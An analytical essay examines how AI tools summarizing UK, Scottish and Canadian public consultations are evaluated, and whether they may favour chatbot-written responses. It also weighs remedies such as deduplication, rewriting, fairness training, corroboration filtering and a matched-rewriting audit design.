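A reviewer who starts from a tool's ticked boxes may leave a doubtful tick in place. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much this can matter. The department developed CAT with the Alan Turing Institute and has used it on about 200,000 responses. CAT scored 0.75 on about 9,100 responses when people had assigned the themes without seeing its output, and 0.93 on 720 responses when researchers corrected its output. The department warns that seeing the output risks "anchoring" reviewers, but the two tests used different consultations, so the whole gap can't be attributed to this. Consult's scores in Scotland and on disability benefits all come from reviewers who started with its ticks.

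Having reviewers start from Consult's mapping also distorts the comparison with human agreement. For example, an answer might raise themes A, B, C and D. Consult assigns A and B, one reviewer adds C, and the other adds D. Consult's F1 against each reviewer is 0.8, but the reviewers' F1 against each other is only 0.67. Consult looks more reliable than either reviewer, although it found the fewest themes. In the benefits evaluation, both reviewers in each pair worked from Consult's mapping, so the finding that Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with each other is weaker evidence of human-level accuracy than it sounds.

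The two benefits scores also came from different phases of the evaluation, and the themes changed between them. Scores can differ greatly between phases. On responses that a campaign had collected through its own website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored about 0.86. Incubator for AI treats the rise as an encouraging improvement in Consult, but it could equally reflect a different theme list or more lenient checking.

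For the water review, the government also reported that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match and the experts had one. If agreement means choosing an identical set of themes, Consult can have matched both groups at once on at most 55% of answers. Its average match with a single group was then at most

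(83% + 55%) / 2 = 69%

This would still be above 55%, but the lead is half as large as the published figures suggest.

### Campaigns in the water review

According to the government's announcement, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) put the exact total at 50,114 responses. Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of them (96%) outside the official questionnaire, and 1,605 came through the commission's online platform.

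The commission's staff used Consult to help find themes in answers that followed the questionnaire. Two of the campaigns had asked the same questions, so staff merged those answers with the rest. They analysed other campaign material separately. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one.

Even someone who knew which responses came from a chatbot would find it difficult to isolate the effect of machine authorship, because the responses were handled differently. Experts read charities' submissions in full, including any text drafted with a chatbot. If a member of the public used the same chatbot to fill in the questionnaire, those answers were counted by theme. A difference in how the final report treated the two would reflect this handling as well as the writing.

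The campaigns were also fairly easy to separate because they used their own surveys or a fixed template. A tool like Philip Morris's, which writes a different letter for each sender, would produce responses that look as if they came from unconnected individuals. Even a small number of these letters could affect which themes appear most common. One open question drew 361 answers, and the most common theme, nationalisation, appeared in about 69 of them (19%). About 70 differently worded letters making some other point would have made that point just as common.

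### Errors that an average can hide

An average F1 can conceal unequal accuracy between groups. If 80% of answers were human-written with an F1 of 0.73, and 20% were machine-written with an F1 of 0.88, the overall score would be

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.76

which is what Consult scored in Scotland. Nothing in the published score distinguishes this from equal accuracy.

Comparing F1 between the groups would reveal that gap but could miss a more serious problem. F1 treats missed and unnecessary themes in much the same way, while a count of themes does not. The following record is hypothetical.

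| | Themes present in each answer | Themes the tool assigns | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written answers | 3 | 2, both correct | 0.8 |
| 100 machine-written answers | 2 | 3, including both correct ones | 0.8 |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups by this measure. Yet machine-written answers account for 40% of the themes in the record (200 of 500) and 60% of those the tool counts (300 of 500). To detect this kind of overweighting, an evaluation would have to report precision and recall for each group, or at least how many themes reviewers added and removed.

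The benefits evaluation shows that a comparison between groups is practical. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for respondents who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers changed 27.0% and 27.6% of the mappings, respectively. That is good evidence against a large difference in overall accuracy, but the analysis doesn't give additions and removals separately for the two groups. Across the whole review, people added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult's main fault was leaving themes out. If Consult left out more themes from one group's answers and wrongly assigned more themes to the other's, both figures could still have been about equal between the groups.

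The Department for Transport tested CAT for differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Speakers of English as an additional language had slightly lower scores, but the difference was not significant. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that small language errors hardly affect summaries.

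The 3,612 answers in that analysis came from people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Only seven answers or participants in the sample represented people without formal qualifications, and eleven represented people aged 70 or over, so the department could not examine either group. The people whose writing differs most from a chatbot's may well be among those missing. The test also covered only assigning themes, not the earlier step of deciding which themes to list.

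### Which points become themes

Even-handed mapping can't correct a theme list that machine-written answers have skewed.

DSIT tested an early version of Consult's theme generation on synthetic data. Its engineers created personas and generated answers containing themes they already knew. They concluded that Consult's themes represented the data well and that spelling and grammar errors did not cause trouble. They tested the second step, theme mapping, on real responses from a historical consultation, with two policy advisers each reviewing 200 answers to each of three questions.

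That choice could make a tool look better than it is. The Department for Transport describes a 2024 experiment by Francis and colleagues that tested whether 20 models could find the themes people had identified in a set of responses. Each model found between 46% and 80% of the themes. The models performed much better on responses generated by a language model.

Of the evaluations, this comes closest to comparing responses by authorship, and it points towards an advantage for machine-written text. But the two sets of responses were not matched for content. The generated answers may have expressed each theme more clearly or contained fewer unusual points. Either difference could also occur in a real consultation, where it would make chatbot-written answers more likely to supply the themes. The experiment can't show whether a model would extract more themes from a chatbot's version of an argument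 than from a person's version of the same argument.

CAT makes several passes through the responses, each in a different random order, then merges the resulting themes. This should reduce any advantage a response gets from appearing early in a prompt. It wouldn't remove a preference for machine-written points if the model had that preference on every pass.

In the test where people had drawn up their own lists, CAT found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Some may have been real points that people had missed or thought unimportant, and others may have been inventions, but the department did not sort them. An authorship comparison would also require identifying who wrote the responses behind the 41 missed themes and the extra ones.

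Mapping can sometimes expose a gap in the list, but Consult did this poorly in Scotland. Reviewers and Consult could each mark an answer as giving no reason or giving a reason not on the list.

| Label | Times Consult used it | Times reviewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1,086 | 723 |
| Other | 47 | 793 |

In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", because they had found a reason where Consult had recorded none. Not every "Other" marked a new argument, since reviewers sometimes used the label for a generally negative answer or forgot that a suitable theme already existed. They later found that the long list had contained most of the missing themes before it was condensed and edited.

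Answers with unlisted or indirectly stated reasons seem most at risk here. A chatbot answering a consultation question will usually state a reason outright, often a common one. A dairy farmer's answer that describes the calving season without naming an objection is more likely to be filed under "No reason given". This could plausibly lead a summary to overweight chatbot answers, but Makinson and colleagues did not record which answers came from chatbots, so their figures can't show whether it happened.

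Reviewers found missing themes less often in the benefits evaluation, where they chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, than in the Scottish answers, where they added "Other" to 14%. A tool with a low overall rate can still miss a rare but important point.

CAT is designed to preserve rare points as "golden insights". Reviewers of live consultations kept most of its suggestions, and the department reports that CAT found 90% of the rare themes on the final list. However, the list started with CAT's own suggestions, and reviewers read only a random sample of responses. The department chose a sample size that made them unlikely to miss a main theme, but they could easily miss a rare one. If five people in 10,000 make a point and a reviewer reads 200 responses, the chance of seeing it is only about 10%. The 90% figure therefore mostly shows that officials accepted the rare themes CAT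 suggested, and it is little evidence of how many CAT overlooked.

### Local plan pilots

Local plans set out where an area will allow building, and in England the consultations on them are large. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, and the University of Liverpool developed a tool called PlanAI to summarize the responses. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), from the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), describes how PlanAI identifies which parts of each submission concern which policies, then writes summaries by policy, chapter or proposed site. In the first trial, it processed three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

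PlanAI uses a model trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data. Much of that data must predate ChatGPT, so the tool may be better adapted to local people's writing than a general chatbot is. The pilots measured time and asked officers about quality, so it is still unknown whether this training reduces a preference for machine-written text.

Five other planning authorities then tried PlanAI on old and new consultations. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, though some authorities needed two or three weeks to remove personal details, format their data and repeat the analysis. It gives no accuracy score that can be compared with Consult's or CAT's.

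Officers found mistakes. In Greenwich, PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. Some early reports listed issues without showing which had drawn many responses and which few. The teams adjusted the tool, but they still had to choose whether to count comments or respondents. Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, an average of five each. Counting comments rather than respondents would give extra weight to anyone who uses a chatbot to object to many policies.

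Around 5% of respondents to Greater Cambridge's latest local plan consultation opted out of AI summarizing, and officers analysed their responses by hand. People who opt out may also be less likely to write with a chatbot. If so, any difference in how human and machine-written responses were summarized would partly reflect differences between the officers and PlanAI, the AI tool.

Greater Cambridge also uses a model before a response reaches the councils. An "instant summarisation tool" condenses each comment as a person submits it, and the person can amend the result. If PlanAI or an officer worked from those summaries, every contribution would already be in a model's words, so a preference for machine style would have little effect. A detail left out of the first summary could still be lost for good. The chance to amend the summary is a real safeguard, but only if respondents notice the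 omission. The ministry gives no figures for how many people amend their summaries.

### Two baselines for the Canadian audit

Mahajan has published two accounts of how well official summaries covered responses to Canada's AI strategy consultation, with opposite findings on average coverage.

In the April 2026 version, Mahajan found that coverage was 9.1% lower than a random baseline for the summary on education and skills, and 8.0% lower for the summary on safe AI and public trust. These results suggested that officials could have represented the public better by picking a few responses at random. In a revised abstract, Mahajan reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model used for scoring.

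The difference comes from what counted as random text. For the first baseline, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated each person's whole response as one sentence of a summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. A response combined answers to up to three questions and could run to several paragraphs. The official summary had six ordinary sentences, so the random version could contain far more text and address several questions in each of its six parts.

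The revised baseline uses random text of exactly the same length as the summary, which can reverse the result. In a made-up example, the official summary has an average coverage of 0.50 and six whole responses average 0.55, so the summary is 9.1% worse than random. If random text of the summary's length averages 0.48, the summary is instead 4.2% better than random.

Comparing summaries with random excerpts of equal length is fairer, because a longer text can cover more. A competent summary should still beat random excerpts by a clear margin, and here the result was not robust to a change of embedding model. Random excerpts do have one advantage over any summary, because they are participants' own words and may resemble other participants' answers in style as well as content.

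Mahajan also selected text from the submissions to see how much coverage was possible within the same length. Even on submissions not used to choose the text, these selections had better coverage than the summaries, both on average and for the worst-covered submissions. The summaries could therefore have covered more without being longer. However, the method chose text for its coverage score, and a high score doesn't guarantee a readable or balanced summary.

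### Critical and distrustful responses

After the change of random baseline, coverage was still lowest among people who criticised educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. In the April version, 78.6% of responses in the first group and 88.1% in the second scored below the threshold for exclusion, while almost none did in the best-covered groups. The change could not affect this pattern because the threshold depended on the average and spread of the participants' own scores.

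The pattern is a warning sign, but 88% exclusion doesn't mean that the summary omitted the views of 88% of those people. One of its six sentences on trust mentions both strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. However, many in the worst-covered group rejected AI altogether or doubted that oversight could work, which is different from wanting stricter rules.

Other results suggest that the education summary softened some views. Mahajan used GPT-4o-mini to compare the summary's six sentences with the closest responses. It judged four sentences more neutral than those responses, one to match their stance and one to contradict it. Of 20 concepts found in both the summary and the responses, 15 kept their original force and five, mostly concerning urgency, opposition and risk, became weaker. Such softening would change chatbot prose less if that prose was already moderate in tone, but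 a language model made the judgements and nobody labelled the responses by author.

Mahajan also draws a conclusion from vocabulary, but it is harder to accept because any short summary of a large record will leave out most of its phrases. About 77% of the education summary's key phrases also appeared in responses, but only 13% of the responses' key phrases appeared in the summary. He calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression, which he expects to produce roughly equal figures. Yet a summary made of six sentences copied word for word from the public's responses would score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second.

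The audit also can't show how much of the softening came from a language model. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the ministry said its report used some pipeline output directly and paraphrased other parts. Mahajan attributes the uneven coverage to the way language models summarize. Without a summary written by people alone for comparison, the audit can't rule out that officials would have chosen the same emphasis without a model, or that they introduced some of it while editing.

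### Text features and possible chatbot use

Mahajan estimated how coverage varied with several features of the writing, adjusting for the other features he had measured, but he did not separate responses by authorship.

| Feature of the response | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Among the shortest fifth | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Far from the centre of its opinion group | −0.010 | −0.006 |
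| More assertive wording than usual | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| More hedged wording than usual | +0.003 | +0.014 |

Length offers the clearest possible advantage for chatbots, since they seldom produce very short answers unless asked. Imagine that 20% of responses are machine-written and none of those is among the shortest fifth. A quarter of the human responses would then be in that group, and their average coverage would be lower by

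0.25 × 0.039 ≈ 0.01

even if the summarizer took no account of who had written what. An auditor with authorship labels would have to decide whether to call this overweighting. A two-line answer may contain less to summarize, or it may state an objection that the summary should have included.

The results for tone are more puzzling, because both hedging and assertive words such as "must" and "essential" went with higher coverage. The result for assertive words resembles the preference for confident wording in paper reviews. Mahajan suggests that hedged responses may sound more like policy summaries, which use qualified language. The adjustments may also have missed differences in how people develop an argument, which the word lists could pick up. Mahajan acknowledges that education, expertise and language background could affect both writing and coverage, so these estimates don't show what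 would happen if someone rewrote their own response.

Of the 2,392 people who answered on both education and trust, 154 fell below the coverage threshold on both. The odds of exclusion on one topic were 6.65 times as high for people excluded on the other. Mahajan suggests that people keep the same writing style and outlook across subjects. Chatbot use might also persist, because a person who pastes one question into a chatbot will probably paste the next. The responses are public, so a researcher could estimate how many came from models.

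## Remedies and how well they work

An agency can act before the summarizer reads the record, while it summarizes, or after it produces a draft. Most published remedies target other imbalances, such as those between positive and negative reviews or between early and late speakers. None of the experiments below compared human-written with machine-written contributions to the same record, so they show that a technique can change what a summary covers, but not whether it would correct overweighting of machine text.

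### Screening, merging and labelling

The bluntest remedy is to run a detector over the record and leave out whatever it flags. In the earlier example of a record with 5% machine text, the agency would remove 45 machine-written contributions and wrongly discard 48 that people wrote themselves. It would also discard arguments, and a US agency has to respond to a significant argument whoever wrote it. It can't safely ignore a comment because the prose looks machine-written. The British health department had better grounds for rejecting most responses to its smoking consultation. It looked at how they were submitted and how respondents moved through the form, which doesn't penalise people for writing predictably.

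Merging near-duplicates removes repetition while keeping the argument. A tool groups contributions that make the same case, passes one to the summarizer and records how many people sent the others. To catch rephrased letters, the tool has to compare meanings, usually with embeddings. Embeddings handle stance poorly, so the tool might merge a letter supporting a ban with one opposing it.

Merging limits the effect of volume, but it could strengthen a preference for machine phrasing, depending on which contribution the tool picks to represent each group. If it picks the one closest to the group's average, it will probably pick the campaign's standard wording, and someone who made the same point in their own words will appear only in the count.

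Labels showing each contribution's origin would help an auditor, but the summarizer shouldn't receive them, because models cited text less often when a label attributed it to a language model. An agency could instead ask on the form whether respondents used a chatbot to translate, polish or draft their answers, and keep the replies in a separate file. People would have little reason to admit using a chatbot if the agency then gave their answers less weight.

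### Rewriting every contribution

If a summarizer prefers machine wording, an agency could remove the difference in wording by having one model rewrite every contribution, including the machine-written ones. Chen and colleagues tried this with models acting as judges. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, the judges' preference for their own answers fell by more than half in one small Llama model, from 3.3 points to 1.4 in a larger Llama model, and from 8.4 to 5.9 in a small Qwen model. Some of the bias remained, possibly because it concerned content. All the answers came from models, so the test provides no direct evidence about human text.

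Chen and colleagues checked whether the rewriting had preserved the content by comparing embeddings of one model's answers before and after. The embeddings largely overlapped. A consultation would need a stricter check, because losing one concrete detail may hardly change an embedding.

Rewriting can remove detail and force from testimony. The dairy farmer's "Nobody on the farm has an hour to spare during calving" might become "the deadline coincides with a period of high workload", while the chatbot's paragraph about flexibility would barely change because it was already written in that style. Rewriting would therefore remove the chatbot's advantage in style by weakening the testimony of the farmer, whom the remedy was meant to protect.

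A more drastic remedy is to have a model split each contribution into short claims that each make one point, and to give the summarizer only those claims. This removes tone and polish, but it can keep details such as the calving season if the instructions require every objection to stay attached to its reason. However, a chatbot letter with four points becomes four claims, while the farmer's story becomes one. A list of claims could therefore increase the advantage of contributions that make many points, unless the agency decides in advance how much weight each person gets. A sensible compromise would be to use the claims to decide what the summary covers, and to take its examples and quotations from the originals.

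### The dispute over discounting

Some people would give AI-assisted contributions less weight even if the summarizer treated them fairly. Writing a letter used to take time, which limited how many anyone could send and gave officials a rough sign of how much the sender cared. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe a related worry among critics of AI in democracy. These critics argue that communities need to be able to verify that a message represents their members' views, and that systems that can generate unlimited text make this impossible.

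The case against discounting machine-written contributions is that some people need a model's help to take part. Enríquez and colleagues argue that translation, simpler language and help with wording bring in people whom language or literacy barriers would otherwise exclude. They cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a model's suggested rephrasings during political conversations improved mutual understanding without changing people's views on policy. A discount would penalise a recent immigrant who used a chatbot to translate an answer, or a person with dyslexia who used one to organise it, but not a trade association that pays staff to write.

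These positions conflict less if the agency considers how many contributions a person sends separately from how much help they had writing them. Some deliberation platforms, including Pol.is, verify identity and limit contributions per user but allow pseudonyms. This limit stops one sender from submitting 400 letters, and nobody has to judge the prose. However, identity checks may deter people who distrust the authorities, and they wouldn't have stopped Philip Morris's tool, which helped thousands of customers send one letter each. An agency can treat such letters as a campaign and report its size and shared arguments separately, as the Independent Water Commission did with some of its campaign material.

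Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people express themselves rather than speak for them. That is a good principle for designing a platform, but an agency that sees only the finished text can't reliably tell which the AI did, even with a detector.

Discounting all machine-written contributions is therefore hard to defend. The case for discounting them is strongest when officials use a consultation to learn what people believe or know, because a letter drafted by a chatbot is weaker evidence of both. Authorship matters much less when officials are collecting arguments.

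### Shuffling, repeating and counting

When a summarizer is run only once, with its input in one order, the quality of the summary depends a lot on chance. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) studied 12 sessions of online deliberations in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts. They had GPT-4o condense each session's questions into a short list 100 times, shuffling the order each time. They scored each list on how badly it left out groups of participants, so lower scores were better. In one session, the average score was 0.78 and the best was 0.42.

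An agency could summarize the record repeatedly, shuffling the contributions each time, to find a more representative summary. Shuffling removes only the advantages that come from position. If the model prefers machine text, averaging 100 runs measures that preference more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Picking the run with the best coverage score can even give machine text more weight if the score rewards machine-like wording.

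A frequency-framed prompt has the model count the contributions on each side, then write a summary that matches those proportions. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested such prompts with five models on sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets. The sets were split between two sides, either evenly or 75 to 25. The researchers compared each side's share of the statements in the summary with its share of the input.

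Larger models improved most, especially when the prompt also told them to be fair or to reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, one measure of disproportion on the tweets fell from 38.4 to 33.0 for Llama 3 70B. The 8-billion-parameter version got worse on reviews with the basic prompt, from 28.0 to 33.9. In one example, where the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the small model skipped the count and went straight to the summary. (The caption of the results table describes increases as improvements, but the measures and the paper's discussion imply the opposite.)

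Summaries were fairest when the prompt included the true counts. This supports using a separate tool, such as Consult, to count themes before another model writes the summary. The counts would still reflect any bias in the list of themes.

Prompts that ask for proportional summaries would also make flooding more effective. Suppose 700 people are evenly divided on a proposal and a campaign adds 300 generated letters against it. The share opposed rises from 50% to 65%, and a summarizer that follows the prompt will reflect the higher figure. An agency that wants proportional summaries first has to decide whom to count.

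### Training for fair coverage

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) changed the model rather than the prompt. They used preference training, which uses pairs of outputs to teach a model to produce more of one kind and less of the other.

To make a pair, their method summarizes a set of documents and finds which group the summary covers most and which it covers least. It then writes two more summaries, one after removing a random 10% of the documents from the most-covered group and one after doing the same with the least-covered group. The fairest of the three summaries becomes the preferred example, and the least fair becomes the rejected one. Training gives more weight to pairs that would correct the model's current bias.

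The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The groups were positive, neutral and negative product reviews; tweets from the left, centre and right; and tweets for and against a position. Coverage Parity, which averages signed gaps over many summaries, fell from 1.30–1.57 to 0.43–0.50. Equal Coverage, which measures the imbalance in each summary, fell from about 5.1 to 4.0–4.5. Training removed more than 60% of the consistent lean but only 12% to 21% of the imbalance in individual summaries. An agency usually publishes one summary of each record, so the imbalance in individual summaries matters more to it.

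Human annotators compared 30 pairs of review summaries and judged this method's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the one from ordinary preference training fairer in nine. A judge model rated the quality of this method's summaries about as highly as that of summaries generated before training.

To use the method on mixed records, an agency would need to know which training documents were machine-written. Detector labels would be a poor way to identify them, because the model could learn to treat predictable human writers as machines. Matched rewriting would provide reliable labels and keep the points the same. Without that match, training for equal coverage could suppress one group's points because that group made more of them. The training sets contained only 8 to 30 short documents each, so the effect on thousands of consultation responses is uncertain.

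### Staged summaries of parliamentary debates

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested whether dividing summarization into stages helps. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. In the simplest version, the model summarized the whole debate in one step. In another, the prompt also told it to give all speakers equal attention.

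In the version with the most stages, the model first summarized each speech under set headings for issues, positions, arguments, proposals and a few quotations. It then summarized the material under each heading across all the speeches and combined the results.

To score the summaries, the researchers had a separate model read only the finished text and write down what it contained about each speaker. They then compared each account with that speaker's speech. This method catches errors that an overall comparison tends to miss. In their toy debate about spending on doughnuts, swapping two speakers' positions lowered the overall score only from 0.79 to 0.72, but lowered the average score per speaker from 0.77 to 0.50.

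Most models favoured speakers near the start or the end, and asking for equal attention had no significant effect on this. Staging reduced the bias in all five. The regression coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 imply these average scores:

| Position of the speech | One step | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the debate | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| End | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Staging helped later speakers and reduced the first speakers' advantage. Speakers of languages other than English still fared worse in the Claude models, however, and left-of-centre parties still fared better overall.

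The speeches all predate chatbots, but the design has some appeal for mixed records. Each contribution gets its own form before any of them compete for space in the summary, so length and polish should matter less in the later stages. The form could still favour chatbots, because a chatbot's letter will usually have something for every heading, while the dairy farmer may describe a problem without proposing anything. Filling in the form also rewrites the contribution and can lose the same details, although the quotations should preserve some of them.

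The result may depend on the headings. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which staged summaries helped with scientific papers but did harm with every other kind of text. They chose headings from research on political bargaining so that the stages would match what speakers do in a debate. A consultation would need headings that suit its answers, including one for personal experience.

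### Corroboration scoring

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, filter sources by how well other sources corroborate them. The method randomly divides the sources in half. A model drafts a summary of one half, splits the draft into claims, and records whether each source in the other half supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The halves then swap roles, so no source influences the claims used to judge it.

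For each pair of sources, the score is

agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

Two sources agree when both take a stance and the stances match. The second term measures how often their stances would match if they didn't depend on the content of the claims. Two sources that contradict everything agree on every claim, but they agree just as often across different claims, so their score is zero. The method averages each source's scores over the other sources, drops the sources whose average is below a threshold and summarizes the rest.

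This worked very well on factual questions. Each question came with four faithful sources, one correct but very short source, and two false sources, one of which contained hidden instructions to the summarizer. The share of summaries with the right answer rose from 25% to 72% on one question set and from 16% to 77% on another. A model wrote all the sources.

The short, correct source scored 0.039 on average on one question set and 0.053 on the other, both below the cut-off of 0.06, so the filter would often have dropped it along with the false sources. A source that addresses fewer claims has fewer chances to match other sources, so a consultation filter like this would disadvantage short answers.

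Jiang and colleagues also tested a coordinated group of four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by simple majority ranked the group highest, while their method scored it close to zero. Summaries gave the right answer 74% of the time with the filter and 8% without it. The test differs from a real campaign, which repeats a particular story instead of contradicting everything.

Take a record with 40 campaign letters, all generated from the same brief, and 60 responses that people wrote independently. Suppose every letter supports the same half of the claims and doesn't mention the others. Two letters then agree on the same claim half the time and on two different claims about a quarter of the time, which gives

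0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

Suppose that each person supports a random tenth of the claims. Two people agree on the same claim 1% of the time and on different claims 1% of the time, so their expected score is zero. The same is true of a letter paired with a person. Averaged over the other 99 contributions, a letter scores

(39/99) × 0.25 ≈ 0.10

With the cut-off at 0.06, the filter would keep the campaign letters and drop most contributions from people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates break their assumption of independent sources. They recommend removing near-duplicates first, but reworded campaign letters are hard to find.

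Honest minority views fare little better. A point that nobody else mentions counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, so it isn't penalised, and it can reach the summary if its source scores well on other claims. But if a farmer writes only about calving and nobody else mentions it, the farmer's expected score is zero and the submission is left out. Jiang and colleagues accept that when ten sources assert one thing and one asserts the opposite, their method provides no reason to favour the one. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation, which in a consultation would help established organisations more than individuals.

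Corroboration could help officials find factual claims that need checking. But using it to filter responses to a consultation, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong, would favour groups that organise to repeat the same point.

### Links from claims to contributions

An official can check a summary more easily if each claim links to the contributions behind it. Bertaglia and colleagues' tool already attaches a verbatim quotation to every topic it finds. Links like these expose invented and distorted claims, but they don't reveal omissions because they only cover what the summary includes. The agency therefore also needs a list of contributions that no claim cites, and someone should read a random sample of them.

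Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a more formal record called a participation ledger. It links people's contributions to the changes developers make to an AI system, and links each change to tests that can run again on later versions. It also records what participants consented to and how the organisers paid them. Mushkani designed it for changes to AI systems, but a similar ledger could link a consultation response to a claim, a draft and an official's edit. A test for the calving problem could then run on every draft and show at which stage the detail disappeared.

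The evidence so far concerns feasibility. Mushkani checked that a standard data format could hold the entries and reviewed the documentation of four urban AI projects. Three partly documented how contributions had influenced the system, and the fourth did not. The ledger has not had a long-term trial in a public body. Its links record what the developers say they changed in response to a contribution, which doesn't prove that the contribution caused the change.

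Mushkani warns that a detailed ledger could help organisations track individuals or penalise dissent, and that people might submit low-quality material to earn credit. Pseudonyms and controlled access reduce the first risk but make it harder for outsiders to check the record.

### Audits of representation

The agency could compare how well summaries cover human and machine-written contributions, much as Mahajan compared coverage of opinion groups in Canada. It would need reliable labels for the two kinds of contribution, and a coverage score that doesn't go up just because a contribution is worded like the summary. Asking contributors on the form would probably give better labels than using a detector, though they would still be imperfect.

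De and colleagues use a test that needs no such labels. It comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. If n participants share a list of k questions, any group of n/k people with similar interests is large enough to deserve one. The audit looks for a group that the list has failed and an omitted question that would serve it better. Every member's benefit from that question must be greater than any member's benefit from the whole list. If the largest such group has c members, the score is

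α = c / (n/k)

A score below 1 means that the list adequately represents every group large enough to deserve a question. De and colleagues estimate how much a participant benefits from a question by comparing its embedding with the embedding of the participant's own question; greater similarity means greater benefit.

The lists of questions that human moderators chose failed in six of the 12 sessions. The worst case had 293 participants and 11 questions, so a group of 27 deserved a question. The moderators' list scored 2.23, which means it passed over a group of about 60. GPT-4o's lists passed on average in nine sessions, and the best of its 100 attempts passed in all 12. These results depend on the embeddings, because the researchers couldn't ask the participants which questions they would have preferred.

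An agency could apply the same audit to the points in a summary. Repetition would help a campaign less than it does under proportional counting, since one well-matched point can cover 300 identical letters. But the letters would also raise the threshold for everyone else. With 700 people and ten points, a group of 70 is guaranteed a point. Adding 300 letters raises the threshold to 100, so a group of 80 people loses its guarantee. The agency would have to deal with duplicates and multiple submissions before running the audit.

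Participants can also review the draft. A random sample of verified respondents would be better than an open invitation, which a campaign could flood as easily as the original consultation. Reviewers should say what is missing as well as whether they approve. The teacher who warned about the end of the profession would notice if the summary mentioned only transition support. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer might not remember its second point, so their approval would be weak evidence that the summary covered it.

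### A test an agency could run

An agency can test its own summarizer by matched rewriting, using a copy of a past record so that the test doesn't affect a live consultation. It needs contributions that were certainly written by people, either from before ChatGPT or from paid writers working under supervision. A model from a family that respondents commonly use rewrites each contribution, and people check that the two versions match in content. Using a second model family would help to separate self-preference from a shared preference for model text.

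The agency then builds a record of, say, 200 contributions, including 20 from the test set. It randomly picks ten of these to appear in their human version and uses the machine version of the other ten. It also builds a second record that swaps the versions of all 20 but is otherwise identical. The agency runs its whole pipeline on both records many times, shuffling the contributions and generating new themes each time.

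Before the runs, people list the points in each test contribution. Coverage is the share of those points that appear in the summary. Scorers see neither version of the contribution. If a model does the scoring, people should check a random sample of its decisions, especially those involving negation and concrete details.

For each test contribution, the agency subtracts the average coverage of the human version from that of the machine version. If b is the standard deviation of the true difference from one contribution to another, w is the standard deviation of coverage between runs, and R is the number of runs of each record, the variance of the measured difference is

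V = b² + 2w²/R

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about

N = 7.85 × V / d²

test contributions. Suppose that it wants to detect a difference of five percentage points, so d is 0.05. As an illustration, assume that b is 0.15 and w is 0.30.

| Runs of each record | V | Test contributions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0585 | 184 |
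| 20 | 0.0315 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 0.0225 | 71 |

More runs help only up to a point, because they can't replace a variety of contributions. The formula also treats the contributions as independent, although 20 of them share each summary. If their differences have a correlation of 0.05 within a record, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

With 20 runs, the agency then needs about 193 test contributions, or ten pairs of records with 20 contributions in each. Summarizing both records in each pair 20 times produces 10 × 2 × 20 = 400 summaries. A pilot with two or three pairs would show whether the assumed values are realistic. Detecting a difference of two percentage points instead of five would take more than six times as many contributions.

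On these assumptions, 200 test contributions would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate were one point, the interval would run from −2.4 to 4.4, which would rule out an average effect of five points in either direction. If the estimate were three points, the interval would run from −0.4 to 6.4, so an average effect of five points would still be possible.

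The agency should also measure prominence and phrasing, and repeat the test with different amounts of machine text in the rest of the record. Summarizing the same records with and without a remedy would show whether the remedy reduces the gap, and the checklists would show whether it does this by leaving out the human contributors' details.
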